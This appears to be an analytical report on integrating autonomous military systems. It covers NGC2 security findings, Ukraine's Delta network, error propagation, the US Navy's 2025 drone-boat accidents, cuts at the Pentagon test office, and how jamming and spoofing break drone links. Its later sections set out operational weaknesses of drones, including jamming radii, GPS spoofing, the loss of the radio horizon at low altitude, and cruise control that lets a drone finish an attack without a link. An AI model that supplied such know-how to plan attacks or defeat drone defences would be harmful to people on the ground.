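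### What the 2025 security memo found

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that the first NGC2 prototype gave users too much access. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising it, wrote that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The prototype also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 flaws each that still needed assessing. Chiulli thought an intruder might gain lasting access that nobody could detect, and rated the system "very high risk".

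The memo partly blamed haste, describing an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Anduril had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract. Its engineers had joined the data quickly, but without controls on who could see it.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had put mitigations in place. According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, he said most of the problems were solved within days or weeks, with one application still needing work.

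By August 2026 every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the system, and security teams kept scanning it afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for a compromise. These measures address the unchecked applications, but it is less clear how far the Army has fixed the open access and the missing logs. Army leaders named identity and access management as a priority soon after the memo, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, and the monitoring tools could hardly detect unusual behaviour without some record of activity. All this evidence comes from the Army and its suppliers, who have good reasons to present the problems as solved.

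### Delta, Svod and Glaz/Groza

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. Its developers added functions as needs arose during the war, including drone deconfliction, identification of friendly forces, live video and secure messaging. It takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones, electronic-warfare sensors, allied intelligence and chatbots for civilians. Delta connected only later to older military systems such as Link 16, a data link that NATO forces use, and TOPAZ, a Polish artillery system.

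CSIS attributes Delta's success to this history, in which the developers started from what front-line units needed and connected modern sensors before older equipment. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison with the United States is not quite fair. Ukraine could build from scratch, which CSIS itself calls a privilege, while the Pentagon has to connect ships, aircraft and ground units bought over several decades.

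Maven also grew partly in the Ukrainian way. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that it became so successful because "it has very little structure". She doubted that it would have grown as fast if the Pentagon had made it a formal programme earlier, and worried that its new formal status might stifle it.

Russian drone units now use Glaz/Groza, which civilian developers created in response to demand from the front. Moscow has also begun an urgent project, Svod, to match Delta. According to CSIS, Russia has effectively shelved a twenty-year-old counterpart of CJADC2.

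Delta offers some evidence that joined-up software does not remove the need for people. Ukrainian units that use it still need three to six people for one first-person-view drone, because its map can show where a target is, but people still have to prepare the explosive and fly the drone. Crews might be larger without Delta.

### Bottlenecks in the Carnegie study

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines what happens when such systems reach the units that must use them. He considers integration possibly the hardest step in adopting autonomous drones.

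Steckler's best example involves no AI. The Army paired the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, with Apache attack helicopters. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. Its controls fitted poorly into the cockpit, so an already busy crew had to look away from its own sensors to fix technical problems. Infantry units had regarded the drone as a "valued asset", but a former Shadow operator told Steckler that aviation units saw it as "just a liability". A better data link alone would not have made the pairing work, because the two aircraft would still have had different launch times and weather limits.

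Human air traffic controllers currently keep drones, crewed aircraft and artillery fire apart by applying set procedures, a method Steckler thinks is ill-suited to a battlefield full of drones. This counts against the claim that human input makes missions work, because here the human controllers cannot keep up.

Radio frequencies need similar management. Signals officers have to keep friendly drones on separate frequencies and away from their own side's jammers. In Ukraine, where hundreds of systems operate at once along the front, Steckler found that friendly fire and interference were common. Delta evidently has not solved this, even though Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that it joins every drone, sensor and weapon in one network.

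Some bottlenecks are physical. The catapults that launch larger drones in Ukraine break after roughly twenty launches. Every new type of drone adds batteries and parts that somebody has to store and move. An executive at a maker of unmanned ships asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into an engine intake. A crew would clean the intake and inspect the ship, but there is no obvious solution on an unmanned vessel.

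Whether commanders use new software also depends on trust. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The delay meant that even an excellent update could have contributed nothing to that mission.

### Is the problem organisational?

Picogrid, which sells a neutral data layer and so has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that the integration problem is structural rather than technical. Others agree in part. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Optimizing the Management Structure for the Development of CJADC2* treats the authority of the Pentagon's AI office over the services' very different programmes as a critical question.

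The Army gave this explanation a rough test in May 2026 with its "Right to Integrate" initiative, which aims to make companies open their application programming interfaces, the points through which programs exchange data. Ukraine had required this of its suppliers, according to the Army's account in DefenseScoop. American vendors' products had often needed extra integration after delivery, and the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* acknowledges that soldiers had to use several disconnected systems to build one picture.

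At the first event, Operation Jailbreak at Fort Carson, hundreds of engineers and more than 50 companies worked for about a month on connecting systems, starting with defences against drones. Before the month was over, officials said some of the connected systems were already in the Middle East. DefenseScoop (2026) also reported that participants had set up a marketplace where companies and officials can find each other's interfaces.

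If companies can connect products within a month after keeping them apart for years, engineering was probably not the main obstacle. But the officials' account does not show how well the connections work under attack, and CSIS calls the sprint a patch on a fragmented architecture.

Putting one office in charge doesn't guarantee success either. Steckler notes that a single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, with more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. He also expects that a major war would remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers to military AI, but that integration would still be highly complex.

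An open interface solves only part of the problem. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, compares integration with the Picatinny rail, the standard mount for attaching devices to a rifle. The rail will hold any compatible sight, but the soldier still has to adjust the sight to the rifle. Similarly, an interface can transmit the truck's position perfectly while the two systems assign different times to the camera's observation.

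Some limits come from computing and communications. James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, so it needs its own secure computing, including at the front. The soldiers who lost parts of NGC2 at Fort Irwin had a connection problem that better organisation would not have fixed.

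The organisational explanation therefore explains closed interfaces, clashing formats and duplicated programmes well. Money and authority could largely remove the need for people to carry data across those gaps. It explains out-of-date position data and crowded airspace and radio frequencies less well. Those problems will probably last longer, but that alone does not show that people handle them better than software would.

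### A common standard or a single system

One remedy for fragmentation is to put everyone on the same software. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). But when everyone shares the same software, one fault or intruder could affect them all at once. Axios expects NGC2 to become one of the military's most attractive targets for hackers.

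The old arrangement of eight separate systems was less robust than it may seem, because losing one would still leave a gap if each held different information. Separation did limit the damage from an intrusion, since an intruder in one system had to break into the next. The 2025 prototype removed much of that protection by letting any authorised user reach everything.

An army can join its software more safely through a common standard than through a common program. If several programs follow the same rules for time, position and identity, the army can replace one that fails, and a flaw in one company's code need not exist in the others. Another War on the Rocks article argues that open standards also make complex systems easier to inspect. However, a well-made false report will look valid to every program that follows the rules. Standards are also slow to negotiate, which helps explain why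 a commander might prefer to buy one finished product now.

Buying one product also makes the military commercially dependent on its vendor. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought making Maven the main command platform would lock Palantir in "for a decade". CSIS wants private firms to develop the orchestration layer but the military to own it, so that a chief executive's decision cannot affect it.

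Automatic isolation, which the Army used on the suspicious application, reduces the danger of a spreading attack, but the unit loses whatever that application did, even if the alarm was false. If the application kept drones apart, someone has to take over that job at once or the drones have to stay on the ground.

Whoever takes over needs a recent picture of the battle and some practice working without the software. The soldiers at Fort Irwin had their whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets. Once they trust the tablets, the Army will have to make them keep practising with the whiteboards.

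## How errors combine when working parts are joined, and why tests miss them

Practice with whiteboards prepares soldiers for software that visibly stops. But a joined system can also go wrong while every part does what its designers intended, and then nobody has a reason to switch to the whiteboard. The claim's second premise is about these failures, which tests of the single parts do not reveal. Simple arithmetic explains much of the problem, and the US Navy provided some public examples in 2025.

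### Illustration 1: five stages at 95 percent

Suppose, using invented figures, that the strike on the supply truck has five stages, each stage works in 95 percent of attempts, and the mission succeeds only if all five work. If the stages fail independently, meaning that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another, the chance of success is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Nearly one mission in four fails, even though each supplier can truthfully claim 95 percent reliability for its stage. For the mission to succeed 95 percent of the time, each stage would have to work about 99 percent of the time.

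Real stages often fail for the same reason. Suppose the weather is clear on 80 percent of missions and foggy on the rest, and each of five stages works 99 percent of the time in clear weather but only 79 percent of the time in fog. Each stage still works 95 percent of the time on average. The chain succeeds on about 82 percent of missions, which is more than if the stages failed independently, because failures cluster on foggy days and several failures in one mission still lose only that mission. If all five stages always failed on the same missions, the chain would succeed 95 percent of the time. In fog, however, the chain in this example succeeds only 31 percent of the time, so a commander who plans with the average will badly overestimate its reliability on foggy days.

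The calculation assumes that each stage performs as well in the chain as it did in its own test. A tester usually gives a tracking program a clean picture with the truck correctly marked. In the chain, the program receives whatever the recognition software produces, which may be a little late and slightly off-centre. If the four later stages drop from 95 to 90 percent for this reason, and failures are still independent, the chain succeeds 62 percent of the time.

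It also leaves out recovery. A drone that loses the truck may find it again. If a person or machine repairs half of the failures at each stage, the chain's success rate rises from 77 to 88 percent. The claim about human input depends heavily on who or what can make those repairs.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, study how errors pass from one stage to the next in driverless cars. They call an error primary if a part fails on good input, and propagated if bad input from an earlier stage triggers it. For example, a noisy camera image can lead the detector to miss a car, which leaves a gap in the vehicle's map of its surroundings. An early error makes a later one more likely without guaranteeing it. The log of a missed car looks the same whether the detector or the camera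 was at fault. The researchers warn that a reliability estimate that ignores propagation can understate the risk of the whole system failing.

Errors can also grow as they pass through a system. If a drone's camera is misaligned by one degree, the drone misplaces a truck 300 metres away by about 5 metres, and one 3 kilometres away by about 50. *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes a similar effect in a robot guided by X-ray images. A bias in how the equipment was installed passed through several geometric steps and occasionally produced very large errors, so average accuracy is a poor guide to such a system.

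### Backups with a common weakness

The usual remedy for an unreliable part is a backup. If two detectors each miss 5 percent of trucks and fail independently, both miss the same truck 0.25 percent of the time. With the fog from the first illustration, that rises to 0.9 percent, more than three times as high. If they always miss the same trucks, the backup adds nothing. Shared causes of failure make backups less effective, even though they raise the average success of a chain.

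Some shared causes of error are physical, such as a single battery, antenna or satellite signal. Others lie in the training data. Two companies that train their models on the same public pictures of tanks may sell an army two products that fail to detect tanks under the same kind of camouflage.

Recent studies of language models suggest that shared errors are a serious problem for AI. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer. That answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Buying models from different developers may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting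 Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairing models from different families barely reduced the errors they shared.

Sensors may be less likely than language models to make the same errors, especially if they work on different physical principles. An inflatable tank that fools two cameras makes no engine noise, so a microphone would not confirm the sighting. Once the opponent notices the microphone, they can add a loudspeaker to imitate an engine.

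### Illustration 2: 1,000 objects and 20 targets

Now suppose recognition software examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are valid targets. It detects 90 percent of the targets and wrongly nominates 2 percent of the other objects as targets. These figures are also invented, and they would satisfy a manufacturer. The software nominates 18 of the 20 targets and about 20 of the 980 other objects, so fewer than half of its roughly 38 nominations are real targets.

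The share is low because valid targets are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were valid, the same software would make 90 true nominations and 18 false ones, so 83 percent of its nominations would be right. With only 5 valid targets, 18 percent would be right. If the enemy moves most of its vehicles out of an area, nominations there become less reliable even though neither the software nor the vehicles have changed.

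This is a form of distribution shift, the problem that made the Avengers team's road-camera models obsolete, because drone footage looked different from their training pictures. A shift can also occur when targets become rarer, as in the calculation, or when the same appearance takes on a new meaning. If soldiers start driving civilian minivans, for example, new training pictures do little to help.

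If a second, independent detector with the same error rates had to agree with the first, false nominations would fall from about 20 to fewer than one, and true ones from 18 to about 16. But if both detectors misidentified the same objects, all 20 or so false nominations would remain. Likewise, a person doing the second check would remove false nominations only if they didn't make the same mistakes as the detector.

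### When an estimate becomes a fact

In the first illustration, a failed stage ends the mission. In the second, the mission continues with the wrong object, and whether anyone stops it depends on how the next stage handles an uncertain result.

Suppose the software gives an object under trees a 60 percent chance of being a truck. The command map shows the same truck symbol at 60 percent as at 99. The program that assigns drones finds a truck on the map and sends a drone. According to *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), most current systems of this kind treat the output of earlier stages as correct and do not pass on how confident those stages were. In its example, a car's detector mistakes a plastic bag for a small animal. The planning software brakes hard, which would be reasonable for an animal, and the car may be hit from behind.

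A shared map can make one doubtful report look like two. Suppose a program marks a truck on the map from a blurred video frame. An analyst posts the sighting in a chat, and another program copies it from the chat onto the map. The commander then sees the truck reported by both video and chat, although both reports come from the same frame. Software can prevent this by recording where each report originated, if every program that passes the report on keeps that record.

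Passing on the 60 percent score would help only if it is roughly right. Neural networks can give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data, so the scores are least reliable after a distribution shift.

### Safe designs that clash

Designers make assumptions about behaviour as well as about data such as units, clocks and map references, and those about behaviour are harder to write into a standard. One company may design a boat to stop when it receives an instruction it cannot process, which is sensible on empty water. Another may write steering software that predicts a boat ahead will keep moving as it did a few seconds ago. Both products can pass their own tests. In a formation, however, the stopped boat becomes an obstacle where the second boat's software predicts open water, even though neither company's product has a broken part.

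Delays make such clashes more likely. Slow communication can break up a formation of robots, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). Changes in payload or worn components can also invalidate the designers' assumptions. A boat that stopped within 20 metres during its tests may need more distance when it carries a heavier load.

### The Navy's boat trials

The US Navy wants fleets of small boats that move in swarms without human command. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), such a boat can cost up to a few million dollars. Ukraine's sea drones cost about $250,000, and their operators mostly steer them by remote control. These simpler boats have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, so the American trials were attempting something harder than what had already worked in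 war.

The Navy's setbacks in 2025 began in May, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the incident in November. The boats ran on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. According to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that relays the newspaper's account, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked overnight, towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but its personnel complained in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military.

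The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled. The idling almost certainly had a common cause, such as the shared software or the instructions it received. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 percent chance of idling, the chance of a dozen or more idling together would be less than one in a hundred million.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" and said the Navy had stopped the activity for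 a safety review and was adding procedures. The spokesperson did not answer a question about whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. Reuters' sources said the vessel was made by BlackSea Technologies, which builds the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

The collision happened in July, during a test off California meant to show the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before it rode up onto the stalled one.

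A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error combined to cause both the June and July accidents. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This fits the problem of clashing parts well, since one company built the hull and its controls and another could supply the autonomy software. But the account comes from one anonymous source, who did not publicly explain which message failed or how the boat responded to it. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment.

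The source mentions human error, which matters for the claim about human input because the people supervising these trials seem to have contributed to the accidents as well as dealing with the aftermath.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying autonomy software for the boats, two people told Reuters. The unit did not comment, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy office buying the boats came under review after a series of setbacks.

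The boats have remained in use despite the bad publicity. The GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise in July 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). One of Saronic's Corsairs has since rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz (Altman, 2026, *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*). In October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) covered the first deployment of a larger boat, a medium unmanned vessel. Serious failures in joining the parts evidently did not stop the boats from becoming useful. It is unclear from these reports whether engineers found and fixed the communication problem.

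### Later reports about Anduril's drones

In November 2025 an Air Force plane released one of Anduril's Altius drones over Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force summary for both crashes but gives no cause for either. Anduril called the documented incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

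Two other faults had known causes. During an Army exercise in Germany in early 2025, a Ghost X reconnaissance drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. In an Altius trial, a software fault made the launch tube recoil in a way that raised safety concerns. Engineers stopped the demonstration, found the fault and flew the drone two days later, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

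The early Ghost drone's trouble in Ukraine is more relevant to how joined parts fail. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Even if a flight-planning program produces a good route, the drone can be lost if the route depends on a signal that is unavailable. Anduril replied that everyone had struggled with jamming at the start of the war, and that the Ghost X, delivered in December 2023, incorporated the lessons learned.

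Not every crash of an autonomous machine is a failure of integration. A bad rotor, for example, is an ordinary mechanical fault that testing the rotor alone can often find. Recoil from a launch tube and loss of navigation depend more on how the drone interacts with other equipment or its surroundings.

### What tests of the parts leave out

American policy relies heavily on testing. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that the 2012 directive required rigorous checks of hardware and software as well as realistic trials. They treat the trust that people can place in a machine's performance as an indirect form of human control. If tests miss how joined parts fail, that control is weaker than it appears.

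The most obvious difficulty is the number of conditions to test. For example, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five kinds of terrain, four levels of jamming, ten types of vehicle and five kinds of camouflage make 12,000 combinations. At ten trials a day, testing each combination once would take more than three years. If two cooperating platforms could each run any of three software versions, there would be 108,000 combinations.

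Testers can cover every pair of conditions in the original list, such as fog with jamming or snow with netting, in fewer than a hundred carefully planned trials, without trying every combination. This catches faults that need two conditions to appear, but a fault that occurs only in fog, under jamming and with one type of truck can slip through. Fault-free trials also prove less than people tend to assume, because a system that fails on average once in 100 missions has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

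Testing each part more thoroughly provides no data on the connections between parts. Pan and colleagues found that most public reliability data for driverless cars covers either single parts or whole vehicles, and that neither kind can show how errors pass from one stage to another. A log might show that the camera failed ten times and the driver took over five times, but not which camera failures led to which takeovers.

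Retraining one part of a system can also disrupt the parts that use its output. Suppose a program sends a drone only when the recognition score exceeds 80 percent. Engineers retrain the recognition model, and it becomes more accurate but gives lower scores, so real trucks that used to score 85 now score 75. The new model does better than the old one on its own test, but the drones stop taking off. Strictly, engineers would have to retest everything that uses a retrained part's output. Ukrainian engineers can retrain their microphone network in a week, and a 300-mission trial would often take longer than that. An army then has to choose between an approved system that is out of date and a current one that it has not fully tested.

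A 2 percent failure rate in trials applies to the conditions the testers selected. An opponent who finds a weakness will try to recreate the conditions that expose it in every engagement, so the failure rate can rise sharply even though the software has not changed.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Pentagon's independent test office, under the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), advises the Secretary and Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". It also states, "Hardware and software alone cannot accomplish missions", which supporters of human input could cite.

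In fiscal 2025 the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, roughly in line with the previous nine years. Testing fell short partly because some systems were fielded early without operational tests, and some tests used equipment that differed from what troops would receive. The office could judge the effectiveness of only 11 systems and found 4 of them effective, compared with 89 of 167 (53 percent) over the previous nine years. These evaluations cover all kinds of weapons, and 11 systems are too few to establish a decline.

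DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* chapter describes gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test long-range kill chains that depend on a network. To close them, the office wants representative command networks that can link sensors to weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It also wants test areas where several unmanned systems can operate together, with enough radio spectrum and instruments to record their effects. An army without such places can test the drone, the data link and the command software separately, but may first test them together under realistic conditions in combat.

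DOT&E warned that simulated opponents are falling behind too, because rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

Meanwhile, the office had lost most of its staff. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) describes as redundant, non-essential and slowing the delivery of weapons. The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 that May, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the starting figure at 126.

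The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. But by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on a fast-track buying route. Staff also reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. Two directorates whose subjects included networked systems and emerging technologies were abolished, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

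GAO concluded that the staff cuts at DOT&E "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026). It also found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle. GAO identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case. DOT&E still planned to study how the cuts had affected expertise.

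Hegseth defended this trade in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because a soldier without a drone also faces danger, and a weapon that spends years in testing may be obsolete when it arrives. But it works only if the Pentagon learns quickly from what it fields. Faults in the connections between systems are particularly likely to pass from acquisition into operations, because each supplier can meet its contract even if the parts don't work together.

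### Failures without a denominator

Too little evidence is public to calculate how often these systems fail. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had ended in failure. Anduril said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results. Two crashes would be a 10% crash rate over 20 flights but only 0.1% over 2,000. Reports on the May 2025 exercise are unusual because they give both the number of boats the Navy tried to launch and an approximate number that idled.

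The available cases are also a biased sample. Journalists tend to hear about spectacular failures, especially filmed ones, while companies announce successes. In August 2026 the shipbuilder HII announced that its small unmanned vessel had met the technical objectives of a Pentagon prototype project. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) lists government-led autonomy assessments and tests in degraded conditions, which seem relevant, but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures. Less noticeable failures, such as a drone attacking the wrong empty field, may not appear in news reports or company announcements.

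Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the performance of Anduril's equipment, citing laws on state secrets. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) is a public summary of a classified report from March 2025, which found the Navy's work on autonomy divided by domain and platform. All three of its recommendations to the Navy were still open. The DoW Office of Inspector General evaluated how an intelligence agency had integrated Maven, but its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists the February report on this work as classified. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a list of conditions in which a drone fails would be very useful to an opponent.

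The officials who buy the systems may not have a full record either. The Pentagon's research office estimates that it knows of only 70 to 80 percent of what the services are developing in fields such as AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill would address part of this problem, even if the public never saw it.

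The public record can therefore show that certain kinds of failure happen, but not whether autonomous systems fail more often than crewed ones or whether they are improving. Both sides of the argument about human input lack figures on these questions.

### Simulation, staged fielding and runtime checks

Engineers who favour more autonomy can fairly reply to much of this that they need not prove a system free of faults before anyone uses it. They can look for faults in simulation, put the system into service gradually and equip it to detect problems during a mission.

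Simulation can test the connections between parts, which are missed when each part is tested separately. Pan and colleagues insert errors into a simulated car, for example by adding noise to its camera images or deleting some of its laser measurements. They choose which part receives the error, when and with what probability, and record what happens downstream. Because they know which error they inserted, they have a much better chance of tracing its effects than someone reading an ordinary log. A military tester could delay the truck's position data by 30 seconds in thousands of simulated missions and measure how many drones go to the wrong place.

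A simulation contains only what its developers put into it. If they don't know that two boats interpret an instruction differently, the simulated boats may cooperate perfectly. DOT&E rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy in fiscal 2025 because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their models. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's policies for its main weapons-buying routes largely left out both repeated cycles of testing and digital twins, which are computer models matched to a particular physical system. The Pentagon fully agreed with 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with another 5.

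Staged fielding exposes clashes that nobody thought to simulate. Seven companies began taking unmanned vessels to sea for the Navy in the summer of 2026, and The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) argues that such experiments should become normal. On this view, the 2025 boat trials succeeded because they revealed serious faults off California rather than in a war over Taiwan. That is largely fair, but someone must record each fault, find its cause and tell the other suppliers. A calm exercise also reveals little about how the boats would perform while an opponent is jamming them.

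Runtime checks are programs that monitor the system while it operates. They might detect that a boat is moving faster than its instructions allow, that the truck's position data is two minutes old, or that two sensors disagree. Their designers need to anticipate only the symptom, so one check can catch faults with many different causes. In the five-stage chain, a program that repairs half the failures improves reliability as much as a person who does the same, so these checks are an alternative to some human supervision.

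The difficult part is choosing a response after the check finds a problem. The boats in the May 2025 exercise idled automatically when they rejected their inputs, which made them a hazard to nearby vessels. A drone looking for the truck has no perfect default either, because circling uses up its battery and going home means losing the truck. It could send the picture to an operator to check, if the radio link still works.

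## How the links between people and machines break

An operator can help a drone only if two channels work, one carrying the drone's video to the operator and the other carrying commands back. Either channel can fail on its own, so the operator may see a supply truck clearly but be unable to steer towards it, or may still be able to steer after the video has frozen. The links between sensors, headquarters and drone crews break for many of the same reasons.

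### Jamming, false signals and terrain

Jamming covers a radio signal with noise. A receiver can pick out a command only if it is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency. As an attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the jammer, the commands get weaker and the noise gets stronger. According to Bondar's study for CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with powerful generators to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a 60-kilometre-wide strip of electronic-warfare systems along the border.

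An opponent can also transmit imitation satellite signals that make a drone calculate the wrong position. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, but one that accepts imitation signals may report a false position without warning. Even if the link to the operator works perfectly, the coordinates that the drone sends for the truck will be wrong. An operator watching the video might notice that an expected river is missing, but someone who sees only a symbol on the command map has no such clue.

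Links also fail without an opponent's interference. The radio waves that most drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the Earth block them. The distance at which the Earth's curve blocks them is called the radio horizon. Over flat ground, a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from more than 50 kilometres away, but only from about 22 kilometres if the drone descends to 5 metres. Since an attacking drone has to descend, it often loses contact with its operator close to the target, where the portable jammers are also located.

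### Delay and crowded channels

A working link can still be too slow. Bondar reports that drone operators in Ukraine face signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 64 kilometres per hour covers almost 18 metres a second, so it moves roughly 35 to 55 metres before a command takes effect. The operator has to aim where the truck will be, which works on a straight road until the driver brakes or turns. Attacking head-on is harder than chasing from behind because the drone and the truck approach each other quickly, which leaves the operator little time to correct course.

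Direct video links are normally much faster than this, so delays of several seconds probably come from relays, digital processing or satellite connections. Delays also affect some kinds of human input more than others. Three seconds can ruin a pilot's final approach but make little difference to a commander deciding whether the truck is worth attacking.

Some of the interference comes from friendly forces. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's drone forces, told Bondar's team that Ukrainian jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. Units cannot simply switch their jammers off, because the jammers protect soldiers from Russian drones.

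Adding more machines can also overload a channel that works well for one, especially if each sends live video. In April 2025 the US Navy tested unmanned boats and flying drones together in California using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control so many systems. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, quotes a Navy safety report that found "limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also identified problems with radios from one supplier and a network system from another.

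### What a machine can do when the link drops

Designers and crews usually decide before launch how a drone or boat will respond if it loses contact. The simplest response is to wait, for example by circling until the signal returns. This suits short interruptions, but it drains the battery, and a circling drone is easy to shoot down.

A drone that returns home may regain contact as it leaves the jammed area. But it gives up the truck, and it needs a way to navigate if satellite signals are jammed too. Flying straight home can also lead an opponent to the drone's crew. When it lands, the crew have to deal with the explosive it is still carrying.

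A third response is to continue. VGI-9, a targeting system that drone makers described to Bondar as one of the most widely used, shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the signal. When contact starts to fail, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a cruise control that holds its altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. This prevents a crash from signal loss alone, but the drone flies without seeing what is ahead and could hit rising ground. If the pilot has already locked onto a target, the drone finishes the attack, and nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up beside the target.

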